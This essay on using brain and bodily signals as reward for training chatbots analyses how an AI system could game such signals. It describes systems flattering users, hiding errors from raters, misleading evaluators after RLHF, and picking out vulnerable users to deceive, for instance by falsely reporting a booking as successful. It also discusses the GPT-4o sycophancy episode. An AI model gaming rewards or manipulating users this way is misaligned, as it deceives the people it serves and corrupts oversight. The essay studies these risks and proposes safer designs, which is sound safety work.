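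*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers some later support for typical patterns. It found that certain bodily states occurred more often during some emotional film clips than during others. However, everyone saw the clips in the same order, and the participants were healthy older adults, most of them White and highly educated. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* notes that laboratory studies also tend to choose clips that bring out the clearest examples of each emotion. Success with such clips may not carry over to a reader's mild irritation at a chatbot.

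Even if the prototype view is right, a shared decoder can misread the signals of people who don't fit the typical pattern. Suppose arousal signals approval in 80% of raters and offence in the other 20%. A decoder trained on everyone will learn to count arousal as approval, so T − F will be negative for the minority, and an answer that deeply offends them will earn extra reward because of their reaction.

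Calibrating the decoder separately for each person could correct the reversal. Engineers would need that person's stated judgments to do this, and the correction would work only as long as the reaction meant the same thing from one topic to the next.

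## How an AI system could game the signal

A decoder can read every wearer's reactions perfectly and still not show how the AI system caused them. Researchers were debating this problem more than 20 years ago, when the proposed signal was happy facial expressions.

### The dispute over smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted very intelligent machines to care about people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued against giving them a list of laws, because a clever enough machine would search the laws for loopholes. He proposed that fairly simple programs first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into far more capable machines as a permanent source of reward. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat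 the predictions as reward. Researchers now propose much the same arrangement for brain signals, using a decoder and a neural predictor.

In the column, Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might earn reward for behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore recommended that machines value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

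Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness, and so would quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers his email in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. A system without the power to make either could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work in tests.

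Hibbard replied that this described a crude reflex, not intelligence. An intelligent machine, Hibbard argued, would predict the long-term effects of its actions and learn that happiness goes with family, food, shelter, freedom and meaningful work, and that misery goes with drug addiction. Hibbard gave the personal example of valuing the sound of happiness in a spouse's voice, a simple thing to value, without ever being tempted to produce it with drugs or a doll with a tape recording.

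This reply conflates the information a machine has with what its reward measures. A machine could have accurate information about how addiction ruins lives. But if the reward measures smiles, and a drug produces more smiles than family life does, that information only helps the machine predict which option will produce more smiles. Hibbard would refuse to use the drug because people value much more about a spouse than the sound of a voice.

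The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, added that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognize human expressions better than a person could. In a later message in the same thread, he complained that Yudkowsky had shown only that primitive systems fail, not that the problem is general.

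Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart, but the problem was which of them its learned definition of happiness would count as a positive example. A huge number of definitions fit the same set of labelled smiles and frowns. They all classify the photographs in the set the same way but differ on things nobody photographed. He also argued that even if the recogniser made no mistakes and accepted only real human smiles, a powerful machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

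Hibbard had by then revised the proposal. In a 2004 version, one learning process would keep updating how the machine recognises people and their happiness. Its reward would be the agreement of the people it currently recognised. A second process would learn behaviour, with the happiness recognised by the first as its reward. This would keep the definition of happiness from going out of date. But a machine that can influence people's happiness can also influence their agreement, so it could still game the revised system.

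In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded an error, acknowledging that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but considered it moot. His concession is close to Yudkowsky's second argument, because in both cases the recogniser is right and the machine has changed the person.

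*"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) summarises the design that replaced the old one, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes it in more detail. The machine first learns a model of the world, including each person's preferences, without acting. It then begins to act, aiming for futures that present-day people would value, according to its models of them. Futures are therefore judged by the values of people the machine has not yet changed. Hibbard left open how present-day people would judge a future in which their own values had changed.

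The underlying problem doesn't depend on the powers discussed in much of this dispute, such as rewiring a face, which no chatbot has. A chatbot can make a user smile by telling a joke, and a facial-expression decoder would score the smile whether or not the answer was good.

### Wireheading and access to the brain

The same worry came up again when AE Studio proposed reinforcement learning from neural feedback. Roman Leventov, an early reader, called the idea a direct invitation to wireheading. The word recalls 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

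Wireheading in the strict sense would mean something like overwriting the decoder's output with a higher number, which requires access to the computers that calculate the reward. A chatbot that only shows text to a rater doesn't have this access, but an agent that can run programs on the same network might. None of the experiments with physiological rewards gave a system this access.

In a looser sense, the wearer's brain is now part of the mechanism that produces the reward, and every output affects it. Leventov's charge is stronger in this sense, because the AI system needs no special access to influence that mechanism. The wearer only has to read its output.

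In its reply, AE Studio agreed that whatever neural signals reveal about people's intentions could also help a system trick its human evaluator. It thought this already happened to a lesser extent with existing methods. It had also warned in the original proposal that brain interfaces could give AI systems information useful for manipulation, including facts about people's thinking that the people themselves don't know.

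The pseudonymous writer niplav made a broader objection when someone asked whether connecting AI to human brains could teach it human values. niplav wrote that giving an unaligned AI system access to your neural state is simply bad, and that nobody had explained how such interfaces would help. niplav also doubted the premise, seeing the hard part of alignment as getting an AI to pursue any chosen aim, which is different from understanding what people value.

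The strength of this objection depends on when the system gets the signal. In ordinary training, software turns the recording into a score and uses the score to adjust the model. The model never receives the recording itself, and afterwards it talks to people who wear no sensors. An assistant that reads its user's signals live is much better able to game them. It can try reassurance, detect no effect, and switch to humour in the next sentence. Stored recordings would also help it learn what works on a particular person. The neurotechnology companies' example of an AI that notices "that's not what I meant" and corrects itself requires this kind of live access.

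### Why gaming needs no intention

*The VEP Booster* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how an optimiser can strengthen a physiological signal using little more than scores from that signal. The goal was to find images that, when flickering four times a second, would produce the strongest possible EEG response at the back of the head. A program generated images with various stripes, checkerboards and levels of brightness, and a decoder scored each one from the viewer's EEG. The program kept the two best, produced 20 new images by blending them and adding random changes, and showed the viewer the five most varied. After eight rounds, the average response in five people was 76.5% higher than the response to natural images.

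The program kept whatever scored well and varied it, without any model of how vision works or any goal of influencing people. Training could make a chatbot more flattering in much the same way, even if nothing inside the model represents the reader as someone to flatter.

The experiment also shows that this can be slow with a single viewer. Eight rounds of 37.5 minutes took five hours, and that was only to strengthen a simple visual response. A developer who pooled readings from thousands of raters would be less limited.

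An AI system could game a physiological reward by several methods. No published experiment has yet trained a model on people's live physiological reactions and found it gaming them, but the evidence is more direct for some methods than for others.

| Route | What the system has to be able to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evoking the rewarded reaction | Find outputs that produce the reaction without the quality it stands for | Researchers have driven chosen brain responses on purpose; gaming is inferred |
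| Exploiting misreadings | Find outputs that the decoder or predictor gets wrong | A search for sentences misled a brain predictor, but no policy was in training |
| Hiding faults | Make mistakes that readers don't notice | Shown with human judgments; inferred for signals |
| Making faults expected | Lower what the reader expects | Inferred from how error responses behave |
| Favouring certain people or moments | Recognise, attract or keep wearers who give good readings | Shown with simulated user ratings; inferred for signals |

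### Evoking the reaction directly

Neuroscientists have spent several years learning to design stimuli that produce a chosen brain response. They do this to study the brain, but their methods have the same parts as the proposed training schemes: a generator, a predictor of the brain's response, and a search for outputs that the predictor scores highly.

In an early success in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an artificial neural network to create images that should push a chosen neuron in an animal's brain far beyond its usual activity. They first matched groups of five to 40 neurons in a visual area of the brain to units in the network, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. The images looked like nothing in nature, and they made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. For most of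 the neurons they tested, the researchers could also raise one neuron's activity with little change in its neighbours.

The method works in people too. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023), Gu, Jamison and colleagues used fMRI scans of eight people to build models to predict brain responses, then tested them on six others. For regions that respond to faces, bodies and written words, they selected the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000 and generated another 40 images. Both sets produced stronger responses than images with average predicted responses.

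The photographs did about as well as the artificial images at driving responses in the targeted face and body regions, and better in the word region. A system can therefore drive a brain response by picking from a large supply of ordinary outputs, without producing bizarre ones. A chatbot has a practically unlimited supply of ordinary sentences to pick from.

Gu and colleagues also found that the images worked best in people whose responses the predictor modelled most accurately. Developers want an accurate predictor so that the reward is trustworthy, but accuracy also makes the predictor a better tool for finding whatever evokes the reaction.

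Two later studies extend the result to more people and to deeper parts of the brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) designed images for five visual regions from the predicted responses of four people, then showed them to four others. In three of the regions, the images designed for that region produced significantly stronger responses than the other images did. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) targeted the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion, and report that the measured responses of new participants matched the predictions. The amygdala is closer to the regions Donoso would use for reward, but its activity is not the same as pleasure, because it also responds to threats.

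Sentences are more relevant to chatbots. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) had five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas. Predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, and noise in the recordings limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.56.

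Even this mediocre predictor was good enough to find sentences that raised or lowered the response in new people. Tuckute and colleagues used it to search 1.8 million sentences from existing texts for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. They tested both sets on three new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, the first set raised the response by 86% and the second lowered it by 98%. In four more people, who saw the sentences presented in blocks, the first set raised the response by only 13% and the second lowered it by 57%. The effects were in the same direction in both tests, but their size depends on how researchers present the sentences.

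The brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences that are surprising and slightly malformed. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was one of the sentences chosen to raise their response, and "We were sitting on the couch" was one chosen to lower it. A developer who took a strong response as a sign of interest would therefore reward odd phrasing, while one who took a weak response as a sign of clarity would reward banal phrasing.

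These researchers all set out to produce the response, so producing it wasn't gaming. It would be gaming if a developer used the same response to measure something else, such as the quality of an answer. The experiments show that the ability exists, but not that a language model would acquire it as a by-product of training.

Using live EEG to control mood has also not yet been shown, but *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Ten people memorised a picture, and an image generator used their live EEG to produce images increasingly like it. The participants' similarity ratings rose over the ten steps. In a separate task, the generator produced images meant to make the same people feel better, but it used their mood ratings as feedback instead of EEG. Their average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The same kind of search could presumably use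 emotion decoded from EEG if the decoder were good enough.

Ordinary ratings have already led a widely used chatbot to do this. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed whatever they proposed. OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed to have weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. People tend to like praise, and they rated it well. A sensor on the face or scalp might well have detected the same pleasure without users having to rate anything.

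### Exploiting what the decoder or predictor misreads

In the experiments so far, the search relied on accurate predictions of the brain's response, but a search can also find sentences for which the predictions are wrong. Tuckute and colleagues ran into this problem with a second method. Instead of choosing from existing sentences, they started with a random sentence and changed it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The sentences edited to raise the response did so by 57% in two new participants, but those edited to lower it did not. Many of the edited sentences had become something like lists of words, and the predictor had never been trained on the brain's response to word lists.

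The result is small, but it is the clearest case with brain recordings of an optimiser finding outputs that a neural predictor gets wrong. With the same kind of predictor, the first method, choosing among real sentences, worked in both directions, while free editing produced sentences outside the range where the predictor was reliable. Training a language model is closer to free editing, because the model can write new sentences.

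The MIT work on single neurons supports the same conclusion. Its model predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 54% for the artificial images it had helped to create. Those images still drove the neurons, so a less accurate model can be useful. When developers over-optimise against a reward model, it likewise becomes less accurate on the outputs that the optimisation favours.

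Recording from a living person prevents some of these errors, because the brain responds to the actual output, but others remain. Li and colleagues note that quite different images can evoke similar EEG responses. If a good output and a bad one produce the same recording, no decoder can tell them apart, however much data its developers collect.

The system can also affect the recording through the wearer's body. Suppose a decoder tends to mistake large eye movements for error responses. A chatbot would then earn more reward for short lines in a narrow column, which reduce eye movement, and it might start using bullet points for this reason alone. Nobody has reported such a case, but it would be easy to miss because readers would probably see it as a harmless change of style, or perhaps an improvement.

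### Faults that readers miss or come to expect

If the reward is the absence of an error response, a system can improve its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that fewer people notice. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, n the chance that the reader notices, and T and F the decoder's sensitivity and false positive rate. If an unnoticed error gets flagged no more often than a correct answer, which is roughly what EEG experiments on false sentences suggest, then

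flag rate = F + (T − F) × e × n

With T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, if a system gets 20% of its answers wrong and readers notice 80% of those errors, the signal flags 29.6% of its answers. Halving the errors lowers this to 24.8%, but so does keeping all the errors and halving the share that readers notice. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend toward whichever is easier to learn. That is probably correctness for simple questions, but near the limit of the system's ability, a smooth explanation may be easier to produce than a right answer.

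Language models have already learned to game human feedback that involves no sensors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to a difficult reading question or programming task. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs. Although nobody had asked them to, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to run.

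An error response would have helped those evaluators only if their brains had registered mistakes they didn't consciously notice, and the evidence for that is weak. A decoder may even do worse than a careful evaluator. The evaluator can stop, look something up and reject the answer, while a brain response during reading reflects only what the reader knew at that moment.

A system can also make its faults less surprising. Error responses shrink when errors are common, and part of the response seems to track the difference between what happened and what the person expected. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reader has learned that the system errs a share q of the time. The reader then expects a value of 1 − q. A wrong answer produces a prediction error of −(1 − q), and a correct one produces +q. The average is

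q × −(1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 0

Once readers know what to expect, this kind of signal is zero whether the system errs 1% of the time or 90%, so it no longer shows how good the system is overall.

The damage depends on how developers use the signal. If they compare two answers shown to readers with the same expectations, the correct answer still scores exactly 1 higher than the wrong one, so training can still work. But if the decoder detects only negative reactions, the average penalty per answer is q × (1 − q), where q is the system's error rate. That penalty is 0.09 whether the system errs 10% or 90% of the time. If developers score whole conversations, the early part of a conversation can also set the expectations for the rest. Opening every answer with a warning that it may contain mistakes could soften the reaction to each mistake that follows.

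To learn the slow version of this trick, a system would have to interact with the same people long enough to change what they expect, and its training would have to credit an answer for effects that appear several answers later. Current training often scores answers one at a time, which makes this hard to learn. A system could more easily learn to put a warning at the start of an answer, because the warning takes effect within that same answer.

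### Favouring people and moments

A system can raise the average reading without changing anyone's reaction by changing who is measured, or when. Suppose 80 of 100 wearers give a chatbot a score of 0.8 and the other 20 give it 0.2, for an average of 0.68. If half of the dissatisfied group take off their headsets and leave, the average rises to 0.73, although no answer has improved. This is a mild form of the danger Hibbard raised in 2001, that a system could increase average happiness by killing unhappy people.

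Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a more targeted version with ordinary feedback, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings, for instance by saying that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

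Other language models played the users in this experiment, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how many real people are vulnerable. The experiment does show that a training process can find a small group and treat it differently when the conversation reveals who belongs to it. Such targeting also makes testing harder, because an evaluator who sampled 50 conversations at random would expect to find only one vulnerable user and have a 36% chance of finding none.

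Training on physiological signals would give an AI system a new incentive to treat people differently. The reward from a raw signal depends on how strongly a person's body reacts as well as on what the person thinks, so the system would earn more by pleasing a strong reactor than a weak one. To exploit this, it would have to tell them apart, which it could do from clues in the conversation, such as writing style or a stored profile, or from the signal itself if it had live access.

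When the signal is measured can matter as much as whose signal it is. If software averages the reading over the last ten seconds of an answer, a joke or compliment in the final line could outweigh a doubtful claim in the middle. If a conversation ends when the user is satisfied, the system might learn to rush to a pleasant ending. If wearers become calmer as a session goes on, longer answers will seem more soothing. No experiment with physiological reward has tested any of these effects, but each requires only a poorly thought-out scoring rule.

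### Whether involuntary signals are safer

Involuntary reactions are harder to fake than ratings, but this only helps when the rater is dishonest. When the AI system is gaming the signal, protection depends on whether the person can refuse to reward it.

Suppose a chatbot tells a worried user that the symptoms they describe are almost certainly harmless. The user feels relieved at once, but half a minute later realises that the chatbot never asked about chest pain. A rating given at that point can reflect this realisation, but a decoder that measures the reaction to the reassuring sentence has already recorded relief, which the user can't retract.

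To capture the later doubt, engineers would have to know when to look for it, but second thoughts come at no fixed delay, and some come after the headset is off. The fastest brain responses also leave the least time for judgment, while someone who wants protection from a persuasive machine needs time to work out why an answer seems so appealing.

Deliberate ratings can be gamed too. The users who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery did so by pressing a button, and the evaluators who accepted wrong answers had minutes to think. Reflection helps only if people do it and can see through the trick. A physiological signal might do better when a rater is polite. Such a rater may feel uneasy about an answer but give it a good score because they can't find a definite fault, and the signal could record that unease.

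The GPT-4o episode hints at this. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and small user trial looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway and later said that it should have paid more attention. The testers had noticed a vague discomfort, which is the sort of thing a decoder might detect. They had also thought about it and put it into words, which made it possible to connect the feeling with the model rather than with something unrelated, such as poor sleep.

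Nobody has trained the same model on both physiological signals and ratings from the same people, so it is unknown which allows more gaming. Gaming of physiological signals would probably be harder for users to notice. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days because they could see it in the text. A model trained on users' physiological error responses might learn a rhythm, layout or choice of words that keeps those responses small, and users would find its answers convincing without being able to say what had changed.

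## Ways to use the signal with less risk of gaming

A system learns to game a signal when training reinforces the behaviour that produces good readings. Developers can weaken that link in several ways, and the table lists the main designs from most to least optimisation pressure on the signal.

| Design | What a good reading does | Who wears sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Live loop | Makes the output that evoked it more likely | People throughout training |
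| Fixed recordings | Teaches a predictor, which then rewards similar outputs | One group, once |
| Small weight beside ratings | Adds a little reward to the rating | Some or all raters |
| Weighting the raters | Makes a stated choice count for more | Every rater whose choices are weighted |
| Choosing outputs for review | Lets an output skip a careful review | The first readers |
| Independent check | Nothing during training | A new panel for each version |

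Nobody has compared these designs on the same model. The evidence comes from experiments on reward models and on separate parts of the process.

### Recording once or recording live

A system trained on fixed recordings never tries anything on a living person, so it can't discover new ways to soothe readers or drive dissatisfied wearers away. Developers also pay for the recording sessions only once.

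The recordings can still contain a bad lesson. If readers responded warmly to flattery, a predictor will learn to reward it, and the policy can then flatter far more than any recorded answer did. The policy can also find outputs that the predictor misjudges. In the fMRI work on sentences, this happened when researchers edited sentences freely, but not when they chose among existing ones. A more cautious use would therefore be to let the predictor choose among answers from an ordinary model, without training a policy on its scores. Choosing the best of n answers causes a drift (KL divergence) of at most

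log(n) − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 for 16 answers.

A live loop avoids some of the predictor's mistakes, but it lets the system keep learning how to influence people, and someone has to wear sensors for as long as training lasts. Developers could compromise by working in rounds, in which they record reactions to the current model, train briefly with the decoder frozen, then record again. But over repeated rounds, the system can still learn to influence people, as it would in a slow live loop. The program that searched for flickering images needed only eight rounds to find much stronger ones.

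### A small weight beside explicit ratings

If the signal reward lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of α, gaming it can add at most α points. With α at 0.1, that isn't enough for an answer to win if it trails by more than 0.1 points on the reward model, meaning that more than 52.5% of raters would reject it. With α at 1, an answer could win even if up to 73% of raters would reject it.

A small weight therefore blocks tricks that raters dislike. It doesn't block tricks that they enjoy or fail to notice, because these cost nothing in ratings. How common such a trick becomes depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training runs to its optimum, a trick that raises the signal by ΔB becomes more likely, relative to equally rated answers, by a factor of

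e^(α × ΔB / β)

With α and β both at 0.1, a trick that moves the reading from 0 to 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely. If α stays at 0.1 and β drops to 0.01, the trick becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

The robot arm studies don't indicate a safe weight for the signal, since their best values differed and neither study tested for gaming. GPT-4o's flattery is a warning about added rewards in general. Gradually reducing the weight to zero during training, as in the maze experiments, would eventually leave a chatbot training on human ratings alone, which also have faults.

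This design doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed, so the signal has to add enough to justify the sensors. In the film review experiment, EEG made little difference to the finished model.

### Using the signal to judge the rater

One option is to use the signal only to weight raters' stated choices, for example by counting a choice less when the rater is distracted or unsure. The system then can't win a comparison just by evoking a pleasant reaction.

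The model could still benefit if its answers made the raters who prefer them look more confident. Suppose 40 raters prefer a lively wrong answer and 60 prefer a dull correct one. If the decoder misclassifies excitement as confidence and gives the first group full weight and the second half weight, the wrong answer wins by 40 to 30. Developers can limit this by capping the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If the cap is k, the weighting can't overturn a majority larger than k / (k + 1), which is two thirds when k is 2 and three quarters when k is 3.

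Developers could also weight ratings by the rater's alertness in the pause before an answer appears, when that answer can't yet have influenced it. One hint that this might work comes from the study of false AI-written sentences, where the earliest difference between noticed and missed errors may have reflected alertness. But nobody has shown that this weighting produces a better model. The measurement would also miss lapses that begin partway through an answer, and a poor recording could make an attentive rater look distracted. Giving ratings a normal weight when the signal is unreadable would avoid penalising people whom the sensors measure badly.

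A cheaper way to detect careless ratings is to ask raters some questions twice and check whether their answers match. The sensors would be worth using only if they identified careless ratings that this method misses.

### Choosing outputs for review

Reviewers can also use a decoder to find answers that made readers uneasy. No reward then depends on a reading alone, and a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time instead of corrupting a label.

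For example, a decoder might catch 80% of the errors that readers notice and flag 20% of all other answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and readers notice half of those errors, the decoder would flag 206 answers, ten of them wrong. Reviewing the flagged answers would find more than twice as many errors as reviewing 206 answers at random, which would find about four. But the other ten errors would go unreviewed, including eight that readers didn't notice.

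If the reviewers' verdicts then feed into training, the model will mostly unlearn the errors that make people uneasy, and errors that don't will make up a growing share of those left. Developers therefore need to review some unflagged answers too, but a small sample can easily miss all the errors. In this example, a random sample of 100 of the 794 unflagged answers would contain no errors about a quarter of the time.

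No experiment has tested physiological flags for this purpose. The nearest evidence is the unease that expert testers reported about GPT-4o, without any sensors.

### Keeping the signal out of training

The least risky design trains the model on other feedback and records people's physiological signals only when a new version is ready. If ratings have risen since the last version but readers show more signs of doubt, developers have a reason to investigate. Mineault and colleagues classify fine-tuning on brain data as a way to specify what an AI should do and make it more robust. Using the signals only as an independent check would fall under assurance, their category for verifying that a system works as intended.

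The check stays independent only while developers don't optimise for it. If they test ten equally good versions and release the one with the best reading, that reading will exceed the average by about 1.5 times the typical chance variation. They should therefore test the chosen version again on different people.

Detecting small changes also takes many hours of reading. The earlier example, with error rates of 3% and 1%, needed about 9,300 decoded answers from each model, or 310 hours of reading per model at two minutes per answer. A check of this size could reveal a large shift in how people react, but it would count rare mistakes poorly. It would also miss any persuasion that still works on the new panel.

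### Measures that support any of these designs

Engineers can retrain the decoder on reactions to the current policy's outputs, so that it keeps up as the policy's mistakes change. The labels should come from experts who have checked the facts, because wearers would label persuasive wrong answers as good. Checking could take a lot of expert time, judging by how often the arithmetic experiments needed accurate verdicts to prevent a collapse.

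Testing on new wearers shows whether a decoder, or a trick, depends on the people in the training data. In the fNIRS study, a decoder did no better than guessing on new wearers. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a panel needs about 150 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But testing on new wearers won't expose a trick that works on nearly everyone, and the images and sentences designed to drive brain responses worked on new people too.

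Asking people a week later whether they still approve gives them time to discover some faults. A simulated user who was falsely told that a booking had succeeded would have discovered the error at the airport. Each question costs little to ask, but the feedback arrives slowly and many people won't reply. The method also misses faults that people never notice, such as a slightly worse investment, and it fails if the system has changed what the person wants, as Hibbard's machine would have done.

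Limiting drift slows every kind of gaming, but some tricks need very little drift. If the starting model opens 5% of its answers with a compliment, a policy that always does so has a drift of log(20), or about 3.0. The scaling results for reward models suggest that 10,000 comparisons can support a drift of roughly log(10,000), or 9.2. A limit loose enough for useful learning would therefore easily allow the compliments, and tighter limits also hold back real improvements.

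Developers can also keep raw signals away from the model, both during conversations and in its training data. The model then can't adapt to a user's physiological reactions mid-conversation, but it can still learn from the scores. The drawback is that assistants can't use the signals to notice a misunderstanding as it happens.

### When two signals share one mistake

A developer could reward an answer only when the reader's rating and brain signal agree. This works well against errors that affect only one of them, such as a slip of the finger or a loose electrode, but badly when both depend on what the reader believes.

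Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and readers notice 70% of those errors. The rating and the signal are each favourable 90% of the time when readers believe an answer is right, and 10% of the time when they notice an error. For a given belief, the rating and the signal are independent.

| Evidence about an answer | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Favourable rating | 8.6% |
| Favourable rating and favourable signal | 7.2% |
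| Any number of favourable signals from the same reader | At least 7.0% |
| Favourable rating and a favourable fact-check | 1.0% |

A developer who wrongly treated the rating and the signal as independent evidence would calculate 3.4% for the third row, less than half the true figure. Adding sensors would only make the developer more certain that the reader believes the answer. The fact-checker in the last row is no more accurate than the signal, accepting 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but the checker's mistakes don't depend on whether the reader was fooled.

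A second reader helps only if they are likely to make different mistakes. Someone with the same background who reads the same smooth explanation may well be fooled too. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement because it gives developers a specific answer to examine, such as one that drew both a high rating and signs of unease.

### Time and equipment

Sensors slow down label collection. Suppose a rater works for three hours and spends two minutes on each comparison, which gives 90 labels without sensors. If fitting and calibrating an EEG cap takes half an hour and a fifth of the recordings are unusable, the same session gives only 60. Collecting 10,000 usable labels would then take 500 hours of paid time instead of 333, plus the cost of equipment and someone to run it. Raters could make 5,000 more ordinary comparisons in the extra 167 hours, so the signal has to be worth more than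 those comparisons. A camera or wristband needs less preparation but gives a more ambiguous signal.

Donoso accepts that brain data is scarce and expensive, and proposes reserving it for the training steps where it would be most valuable. The more cautious designs are also cheaper, because a few hundred recorded sessions could support an occasional check, while a live loop would need people in headsets throughout training.

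### The EU's ban on reading emotions at work

The law may rule out some designs. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, and they count EEG, heartbeats and eye tracking as sources of such data even if the data couldn't identify anyone. "Workplace" includes virtual spaces and covers contractors and volunteers, so hiring raters to work from home and paying them by the task would not avoid the ban.

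A lot depends on what the decoder estimates.

| Decoded state of a paid rater | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction, amusement or surprise | Covered; the Act's preamble lists all three as emotions |
| Boredom or anxiety | Covered, unless it creates a specific danger, as with dangerous machines |
| Interest or attention | Probably covered; the guidelines prohibit schools from using emotion recognition to infer either |
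| Fatigue | Outside the ban, as a physical state |
| Noticing an error | Unclear |

A decoder of satisfaction, like the one that steered the image generators, would therefore be hard to use on paid raters in the EU. Weighting choices by tiredness seems legally safer than weighting them by boredom, although the recordings may look much alike. The error-related potential is the hardest to classify. A developer could argue that it shows someone has seen a mistake, which isn't an emotion, but a regulator could reply that the decoder partly detects surprise.

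The exceptions offer little help. The medical exception requires certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress or well-being. The safety exception covers only uses that protect life and health. The Commission says that employers may not use data collected under either exception for any other purpose, so an employer could not train a chatbot on recordings made to keep a machine operator safe.

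The Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as development work before a system reaches the market or goes into service. A university experiment should normally qualify. A company may not, even if its raters are helping to develop an unreleased chatbot, because the decoder is also an AI system and using it on raters every day arguably puts it into service. Systems used exclusively for defence or national security are also exempt, which could matter for the German project on brain-controlled machines, but any police use would bring a system back under the Act.

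The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises further doubts about whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function or systems that infer intentions. The Act's preamble also says that "biometric data" should be read in the light of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which limits the term to data that can identify a person. On that reading, the ban would not cover many emotion decoders, but they would still have to comply with the GDPR. Hungary's regulator applied the GDPR in 2022 when it ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls.

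The ban doesn't cover a customer who wears a headset at home while talking to a chatbot, but the Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists it among the uses whose obligations now start on 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start from August 2026.

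### Laws and consent elsewhere

California moved closer to the European position on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed AB 1883 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer emotional states or can collect neural data (Employment Practices Solutions, *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace*, 2026). It defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, so the term probably covers skin conductance as well as EEG. It exempts some employers, including some in industries subject to federal law or contracts. A Californian AI company would need to find out whether a session that raters agree to counts as surveillance, and whether contract raters count as employees.

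Other American rules focus on consumers. By mid-2026, five states had passed laws on neural data, according to Pluribus News: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) explains that states have mostly added neural data to existing consumer privacy laws. California's version lets people limit a company's use of such data to what it reasonably needs to provide the product they asked for, but excludes data inferred from non-neural sources, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Newer bills differ on that exclusion, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*, so a smile on camera might get the same protection as a brain wave in one state but not in another. There is no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission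 can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, as Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

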